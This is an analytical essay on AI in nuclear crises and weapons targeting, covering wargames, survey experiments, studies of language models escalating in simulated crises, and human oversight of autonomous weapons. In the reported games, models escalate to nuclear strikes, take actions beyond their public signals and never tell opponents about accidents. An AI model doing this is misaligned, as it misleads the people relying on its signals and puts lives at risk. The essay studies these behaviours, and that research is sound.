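Political leaders in a crisis rarely look at raw data. Officers and officials select it for them, and a decision-support system would do some of this work by sorting reports, estimating what the enemy intends or recommending a response. Engineers can't train such software on records of past nuclear wars, so they use simulations, exercises and peacetime data. The simulations contain their designers' assumptions about the enemy. In a severe crisis, forces may move in ways that the data did not include, and the software may produce a confident but wrong estimate. Automation bias can lead a hurried officer to pass it on without checking it against other evidence. An officer who has watched a system work well for years may not question it as Petrov questioned his satellites' warning in 1983.

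An enemy could cause the error deliberately. The experts RAND consulted worried that an adversary might hack even a very capable system, corrupt its training data or manipulate what its sensors detect. Breaking Defense notes that remote control of uncrewed weapons also sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working. It was discussing a wargame set in the South China Sea, in which both superpowers deployed large numbers of drones and robotic boats.

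Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russian and Western ideas about deterrence differ enough to mislead software on both sides. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, means holding back or restraining, and includes active steps to limit an opponent early on, while Western deterrence relies mainly on threatening a response. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. If Western engineers assumed that Russia would raise its alert level only before an attack, their software might misclassify a Russian attempt to restrain an opponent as preparation for a strike.

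Human analysts have often made this mistake too. Software could make it worse by repeating the same assumption in every assessment and presenting the result as an objective number. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she does not claim to know what Russia has installed in its nuclear command system.

For *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington tested part of this problem in two exercises in early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players represented Green, a nuclear-armed state defending its ally Orange against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI systems but not how it used them.

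The players did not know that Purple's moves were scripted. In the script, a territorial crisis led to limited strikes on Orange and then to conventional attacks on Orange and Green that hit Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and in later rounds they chose military responses and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

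The two groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy or in their assessments of nuclear risk. But in the last round, the players who knew little about Purple's AI chose a significantly more forceful conventional response. Some argued that they had to escalate to de-escalate. There was a hint of this difference in the first round, when players with the estimate chose the mildest kind of signal 10 times and a middling one 14 times, while those without it chose them 4 and 23 times.

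Jensen and colleagues consider their results evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but that is too strong a conclusion from 29 people. A group this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the players discussed their choices in the same room, so their answers were not fully independent. The one significant difference could also be a false positive, since six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. The result does suggest that not knowing how an enemy uses AI could itself be dangerous. It provides little evidence about misleading advice, because the players were not relying on an AI adviser of their own.

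A game at the Hoover Institution came closer to that question. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) records sessions held between August 2023 and November 2024 on a crisis between China and the United States over Taiwan. People from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how best to use a new AI tool as tensions rose. Judging their own tool is closer to a real cabinet's problem than guessing at a rival's software. The record describes the players' task, but that description is not evidence that they trusted the tool too much or too little.

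*How AI could make wars go nuclear* gives a participant's account of another Hoover game on Taiwan, held in Washington in autumn 2025. A bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a crisis that an AI-enabled defensive system threatened to push out of control.

The script created the danger, so the game could show how players reacted to such a crisis but not how likely one is. As in Proud Prophet, Americans also had to guess how the other side's leaders would think.

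### Threats that a computer would carry out

Schelling's brinkmanship needs a risk that the leader making the threat does not fully control, and a computer with authority to launch could create one. The leader could announce that the system will fire if the enemy crosses a certain line. The threat can then be credible even if the enemy doubts that the leader would choose to bring destruction on his own country, because the launch would no longer depend on his choice.

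Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter to deter an attack on Washington. In War on the Rocks, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz warn that an aggressor could also use such a system. Russia, for example, might invade Estonia or Poland and threaten automatic nuclear retaliation if NATO intervened.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the threat of automated nuclear launch in three survey experiments. The first, in September 2023, asked 800 British citizens to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. One version left the final decision to Putin. In the other, a computer would launch automatically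 if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

People who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the other version. About 20% of them strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft against the Russians, compared with 10.9% of the other group. The automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending, though Schwartz and Horowitz had expected such an increase to be one of the threat's drawbacks for Russia.

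A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, a third experiment presented both threats, in random order, to 117 members of the British Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz found at least some support for their theory in all three experiments but call the evidence somewhat inconsistent.

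Even in the first experiment, 42% to 47% of respondents supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. Schelling's formula implies that people with far more to lose than to gain should back down at even a small risk of war, but many respondents evidently did not reason this way. Some may have thought Putin was bluffing, and others may have cared more about NATO's promise to defend Estonia.

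The experiments also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in practice, because in the scenarios intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Outsiders can't tell how much autonomy a weapon has by looking at it. If NATO did not believe the announcement, Russia would risk an automatic launch without gaining any leverage. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the system is real might frighten an opponent, and that a government could demonstrate the system.

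Activating the system also exposes the leader to the risk of an accidental war. If its sensors give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, the invented rate used earlier for a warning system, the chance of at least one false alarm over a 30-day crisis is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If a false alarm would start a nuclear war, and the government's loss from that war would be 1,000, the expected loss is about 30, three times the 10 it would have lost by conceding in the earlier example. An override would reduce this danger, but if the enemy expected the leader to use it, the threat would lose much of its added credibility.

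The main reason to doubt that many governments will make such threats is that leaders usually want to keep control over nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be unwilling to give it up. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. A decision-support system that misleads a president seems a more likely danger, because a government could install one without thinking it had given up any control.

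### Better warning, concealment and restraint

The same technology could also make crises safer. Comparing independent sensors exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and software could make such comparisons continuously, without fatigue or anger. Horowitz argues that distrusting a reliable system can also be dangerous, because officers who ignore it may miss its evidence that an alarm is false.

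AI may also help a country hide its missiles. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that deception could defeat the sensors and software on which a first strike would depend. A defender could use decoys, false radio signals and misleading movements to make an attacker doubt where the missiles are. In the threshold example, an attacker that no longer trusted its tracking would expect its losses from a first strike to be closer to 900 than 400, and would again need to be nearly certain of an attack before striking. But the same techniques might also fool an early-warning system, so governments would want to deceive the software that tracks their missiles without confusing the software that warns the enemy of an attack.

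Zatsepina describes other proposals in which AI could aid leaders' judgement by simulating more scenarios, helping officials understand an adversary's red lines and training them for crises. She thinks the stabilising uses depend on transparency and trust that rivals now lack. That is a good objection to shared systems or joint verification, but a government can train its own president and check its own radars without its enemy's trust.

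### Why vulnerable states may take more risks

Horowitz thinks the optimists and the pessimists could both be right at different times. He describes three stages in the adoption of a technology. At first, people expect too much of it and may trust it with tasks it can't do well. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come closer to its real performance. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

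Horowitz thinks that how much risk a government takes with AI will depend mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after an attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can keep slower, older procedures and let people check a warning. One that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first minutes has more reason to automate warning or retaliation, despite the danger of a mistake. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does.

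He adds that authoritarian leaders may have another motive. A dictator who fears that officers would disobey a launch order might prefer a system that needs fewer of them. This would strengthen his control over his forces but also remove people who could refuse a disastrous order or question a false alarm.

Russia doesn't fit the theory well. It has thousands of nuclear weapons and submarines to carry some of them, yet in 2018 Putin announced an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, later named Poseidon. The US Air Force planned its new B-21 bomber with a crew, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its perceived conventional weakness, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but then confidence in retaliation can't explain the difference alone. The theory would also be easier to test if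 researchers could measure a government's confidence separately from the risks it takes.

Russian officials have not publicly proposed to let AI decide on nuclear use. In 2021, experts at a defence ministry research centre called for AI to analyse the political and military situation to support decisions about strategic nuclear forces, but officials would still make the final decisions. That same year, Putin said that success in command depended directly on speed and accuracy. According to Zatsepina, Russian leaders also fear falling behind the United States and China, which gives them a reason to adopt systems before testing them well.

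The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and some Chinese military writers have speculated that combat could become too fast for people to follow. Chinese strategists also worry that American missile defences, precise conventional weapons and better surveillance could together threaten China's nuclear force, which was small for decades. In a 2019 study, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war but were fairly confident of keeping a conventional war from becoming nuclear. Leaders who share that confidence might see little nuclear danger in using fast, automated weapons around Taiwan.

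China has been enlarging its nuclear arsenal. On Horowitz's theory, this could make its leaders less tempted to automate retaliation, since more of their missiles would survive an attack. But the larger arsenal also gives American planners more missiles to find and a stronger reason to use AI to find them.

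## Language models in simulated nuclear crises, 2024–2026

Officials preparing decisions in a crisis can now ask a large language model, such as ChatGPT, for advice. These models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write plausible answers to almost any question. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested how these models respond when asked how a government should act in a crisis, including whether it should use nuclear weapons.

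"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he adds that strategists already use models for decision support, where the models' answers shape the discussion. (He is not the Keith Payne who argued in 1980 that the United States could win a nuclear war.)

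Staff officers choose which options and information reach a president. If they ask a model for a first list of options and it suggests a blockade, an air strike and a nuclear threat, but no private offer to negotiate, the president still decides, but the air strike now looks like the moderate choice. A model that omits a hint of compromise when summarising an enemy's message could do similar damage. Leaders can direct a war only if they know what they could do and what the other side is offering, so bad advice can weaken political direction even when people give every order.

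*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of influence as a reason to test models and summarises two studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern. In rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

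### Payne's 21 games

Most of this early work tested models on single decisions or in very simple games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) examined a long crisis in which each side could build a reputation. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and Beta had a much larger army.

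On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. A model chose its action by writing text that named one of 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne's program gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

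The score was a balance of territory, which stood for strategic advantage in general. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead won the game outright; otherwise, the game ended at a deadline or after 40 turns.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three rungs higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told about the accident.

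The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each model has 14 results because a game against a copy of itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | Limited nuclear strike or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | Full strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
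| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three strategic wars, two of them caused by the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the program raised both to full strategic war. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, fairly objects that accidents could only make an action more violent and that Payne's totals attribute the results to the models. Claude's zero is also partly luck, because it often threatened cities, and an accident that raised such a threat by two rungs would have produced a strategic war.

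The one useful finding from the accidents is that no model ever told its opponent about one. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games, and the program told the affected side what had happened and prompted it to consider telling the opponent. In their written assessments, the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A government whose officer had fired by mistake would urgently need to explain, and an adviser that never suggested doing so would be dangerous.

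Claude's public signals were also less reliable at higher levels of escalation. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they were low on the ladder, but went beyond them 70% of the time in the middle and 60% near the top. Limits in war depend on each side believing the other's signals, so officials who used a model to draft both public statements and military options would have to check that the two agreed.

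### What the 95% figure counts

In the main results of Payne's study, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling could mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and Payne adds that crossing the threshold for tactical use was less common. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also uses the figure for signalling in its title. Many readers took the 95%, the study's most widely repeated number, to mean that the models had used nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

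But the meaning used in the press also comes from Payne, who writes later in the paper that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) calls nuclear use "near-universal". This 95% figure covers every action numbered 450 or higher. A limited nuclear strike is numbered 450, but actions 850 and 950 are threats against cities and preparations to attack them, which a model could choose without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a state apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

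The 95% figure is therefore sound for mutual signalling and probably too high for nuclear use. Most games seem to have included a nuclear strike even without those three cases, but a single strike in a long game is enough to count that game. According to the LessWrong critique, Payne's chart shows that the most aggressive model chose actions at 450 or above in at most 11% of its moves.

### Deadlines and the stories that came with them

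Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With a deadline, it typically threatened cities or went further. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but two of six with a deadline.

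One of the deadline games was a contest over rare minerals in which the side with more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike and won. It justified the strike by writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". In other games, its opponents had predicted that it would show restraint because it had done so until then.

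Payne suggests that the way OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 may explain its behavior. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer, which probably discourages violent recommendations. He thinks this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that looming defeat could overcome this reluctance. He cannot test the idea without access to OpenAI's training records.

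Payne also can't be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. In one, the enemy meant to overthrow the government and "all options must be considered". In another, an enemy nuclear attack was imminent, the side that struck first would probably survive, and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. These stakes might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. To do so, he would need to run the same scenario with and without a time limit.

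Gemini chose strategic war on the fourth turn of that first-strike scenario. The scenario instructions said that success required decisive nuclear action, so Gemini was partly following them. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, opened by returning its own forces to their starting positions. It wrote that the intelligence on its opponent was only moderately reliable and that acting on this intelligence could start the war such action was meant to prevent. American and Soviet warning officers had to make a similar judgement during the false alarms of 1979 to 1983.

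### Why no model conceded anything

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of the choices. A losing model might reduce the violence, but it never gave anything up. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

The rules of Payne's simulation explain at least part of the models' reluctance to concede. Territory decided the winner, and a concession could only lose territory. Several scenarios included warnings that backing down would make allies defect or encourage challengers around the world. The two sides also had no way to end the game by agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with a bargain in which both gave something up, but Payne's rules would not have counted that as a success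 for either.

The rules also gave nuclear war a political purpose that a real nuclear war would lack. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both states chose full strategic war on the same turn. A state that launched alone could win on territory, even though the scenario gave its victim nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Nuclear fighting weakened both sides' armed forces, but the score did not count dead civilians or ruined cities. Under Clausewitz's rule for weighing a war's sacrifices against its political aim, those losses would outweigh any territory gained.

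The games are weak evidence of what a model would recommend to a president whose main aim was the country's survival, but better evidence of what can happen when someone gives a model a narrow goal. For example, a staff officer who asks a model how to avoid losing an island by Friday has given it a win condition and a deadline, perhaps without noticing.

The games are even weaker evidence of how people behave in a crisis. Opponents de-escalated after a nuclear threat or strike in only a quarter of cases, but those opponents were also models, in a game that rewarded escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating such games as wargames is a category error, because wargames are a way of studying human judgement and games between models provide data only about models. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what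 a future leader in Kennedy's position would do, but it does not apply to using them to study what a model would advise that leader to do.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while relatively few writers have explained how to tolerate a defeat or stop a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because they want their enemies to believe it, and they express their doubts in private meetings that seldom reach the public record. A model that learns from published text would pick up the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that reasoning about how models weigh such material is very uncertain. They would rather have people play the leaders and use models to write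 scenarios, suggest an adversary's likely responses and sort through notes after a game.

### Asking the same question five times

In August 2026 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published a much larger but simpler test. Jensen had also run the 2023 exercises on how players respond to a rival's AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation scenario asked the model to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

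The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these answers recommended nuclear threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Coverage of Payne's games gave a very different impression. Even so, models that readily suggest nuclear threats could cause trouble if they made such threats look routine.

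The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer could exploit this by asking the same question repeatedly and showing his superiors only the answer he likes, which would look like independent advice. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in a hypothetical 20% of its answers to a question, an officer who asked five times would have a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

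Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer, so an office might get more consistent answers by changing it. But consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the escalation prompts, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The rate of nuclear options varied widely by country, averaging 31% across the models when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But analysts who used a model to play an adversary would also bring in whatever it had learned about that country, including stereotypes. Adding sentences that said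 the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Restraint in a crisis did not extend to other nuclear questions either. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

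### English and Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied the language of the prompt, giving nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one, Alpha, has nuclear weapons. After nine fixed rounds of rising tension, the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. A launch destroys the opponent, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model.

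In the clearest case, Alpha was already far ahead and would win without a launch, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing badly and could win only by launching, the rate fell only from 97% to 90%. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in more than 80% of runs in every language and scenario.

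Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the model's written reasoning separately, using Sonnet in the case where Alpha was far ahead. With both in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs. With an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, the rate was 37%, and with both in Japanese it was 7%. The Japanese reasoning often referred to moral costs and millions of lives. Touchent thinks the model may have learned associations from Japanese writing about the atomic bombings, but nobody outside the company can inspect the training text. The explanation also has to account for the results in French, where Sonnet never launched when Alpha was ahead, while Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time.

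The all-English version of this second test differed from the original only in an added instruction to reason in English, which raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. This is at least as troubling as the previous comparison for anyone who wants dependable advice, because an official could add a similar instruction to a question without suspecting that it mattered.

The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so the experiment resembles August 1945 more than a war that would destroy both sides. It shows how easily wording can change a model's answer, but it provides no evidence about whether fear of retaliation would restrain a model.

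### From test results to real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments. In Payne's, it reached at least the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. In Touchent's, it launched in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language. The experiments described different situations and rewarded different things, so none of these figures measures the model's general readiness to recommend a nuclear attack.

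None of the three experiments gave the same task to people, so it is also unclear what to compare their figures with. Experienced Americans playing Proud Prophet in 1983 also turned to nuclear strikes when they were losing, so a model that does the same may be no worse than the officers it advises. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts in 2024, but their crisis had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues want to collect experts' answers to their scenarios, which would at least show whether a 20% rate of nuclear threats is high.

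A fixed list of options can force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually proposing a mixture of the listed actions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advisers can also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side. Models may also refuse to advise. Some would not answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game.

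Developers replace models faster than researchers can study them, and results for one version are a poor guide to the next. Even models from the same company differ widely. In Touchent's English-language test with evenly matched sides, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Haiku 4.5 launched in 33% of runs, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93%. A government would have to test the exact version it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents, and retest it after every update.

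Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all recorded what the model chose. A real adviser's influence depends on how the listener responds. An experienced official might ignore a reckless suggestion, or he might reject a proposed nuclear strike but accept an air strike he would otherwise have thought too risky. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same crisis and randomly assigning them to work with no model, an ordinary model, or one instructed to favour escalation. If the last group made more violent choices, the model would have influenced the outcome even though people made every decision.

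## Human oversight of AI targeting and autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Long before officers could ask a language model for advice, armed forces were arguing about what a person must do before a weapon fires. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. The policy and the talks concern individual attacks, but a government that cannot stop individual weapons will also have trouble stopping a war.

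### From detection to attack

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a vehicle under trees near a village. Software compares the image with thousands of others and labels the vehicle a rocket launcher. An analyst or the software adds it to a list of targets. Staff officers check for civilians nearby, choose a weapon and estimate what else the explosion would destroy. A commander approves the attack, and a crew launches the weapon, which hits seconds or minutes later.

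People can intervene at every stage, but they can catch different mistakes at each. The analyst may have other intelligence showing that the "launcher" is a lorry carrying pipes. A commander who sees only a label on a map can decide that the target isn't worth the danger to the village, but he can't easily tell if the label is wrong. A pilot watching video from the weapon can turn it away if a family walks into view, as long as jamming hasn't cut the link.

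Under the strictest form of oversight, which soldiers call having a human "in the loop", an operator must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, so it still fires if the operator is distracted. In the loosest form, a commander sets limits in advance, such as an area, a period and a kind of target, and the weapon selects targets within them. An example is Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s and circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it.

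The power to stop a weapon is of little use without time to exercise it. If 20 drones attack within a minute and their supervisor needs ten seconds to judge each target, he can check only six. Limits set in advance can control a weapon more strictly. A commander who lets a weapon attack only radars, over empty sea, for half an hour may know better what it will hit than one who approves a hundred strikes a day from a list.

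The difference also matters when a government wants to stop fighting. If it agrees to a ceasefire, operators can stop approving attacks, and supervisors can recall their weapons if the radio links still work. A weapon constrained only by preset limits will keep searching for targets until its time or fuel runs out, unless its designers gave it a way to receive a recall. It could break the ceasefire by attacking the kind of target its commander intended.

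### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

On 21 November 2012, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter, the physicist who had studied nuclear command in the 1980s, signed Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each attack. American officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and that a commander can exercise judgment when he decides to release a weapon even if he can't control it afterwards.

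The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as a missile does when it homes in on a ship the operator has chosen.

Senior officials must approve most U.S. autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The current reviewers are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries, including the one for policy. They ask whether the weapon works under realistic conditions and against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. Lawyers separately check that it can be used lawfully.

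The exemptions from senior review are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it, and neither do supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The Defense Department does not publish its reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

The department revised the directive on 25 January 2023, updating the list of reviewers, adding its AI principles and creating a working group to advise on reviews. It kept the phrase about human judgment. It also shortened "human operator" to "operator" in the main definition, but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Sari still used the 2023 definitions in 2026. In February 2023 the State Department included "appropriate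 levels of human judgment" in a political declaration for other countries. Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop* reports that campaigners complained the declaration set no limit on which autonomous weapons were acceptable.

### What is known about Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The most detailed allegations about AI targeting concern Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample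 and found the system right about 90% of the time.

If these figures are accurate, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch few of those mistakes. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the figures don't give the number of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside investigator has published an audit of the software or its records, so the claims about short reviews and the error rate rest on the word of anonymous insiders. The army does acknowledge another system, known as the Gospel, which recommends targets such as buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said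 in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

The best-documented use of autonomy in Ukraine is at the end of a drone's flight. A pilot chooses a target on his screen, and software steers the drone the rest of the way after jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot may then be unable to call the drone back. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

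Claims that drones in Ukraine choose their own targets are hard to confirm. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out some attacks without human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentions growing reports that autonomous weapons are already in use. But WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report from November 2026, says people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. A video of an explosion can't show whether the drone chose its target, because the same drone may have a pilot on one flight and not on the next.

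The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and the number of attacks is better documented than software's role in them. American commanders said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that his staff used AI tools to sift data and that people made the final decisions. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the war. None of these accounts shows how long officers spent on each target or how often the software was wrong.

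On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry blamed out-of-date target data, because the building had once been part of the military base next door. That mistake could have happened without AI. An officer approving the strike from a list would have seen an apparently valid military target, and an extra minute with the same list would not have revealed the error.

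### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The directive regulates what American forces may build and use. In early 2026 Anthropic, a supplier, tried to hold them to its stricter terms of use, which prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and the department pressed Anthropic to change its terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, saying that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

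The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step Varella calls retaliation. A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, and her account relies partly on press reports. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the early rulings were mixed.

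The department reasonably argued that an unelected company should not decide how a country's armed forces fight, least of all by switching off a product in the middle of a war. But Anthropic was entitled to refuse to sell its model for a job it thought the model did badly, and it probably knew more than the department about how the model failed. Its refusal did little to limit the department's options once a competitor was ready to sign.

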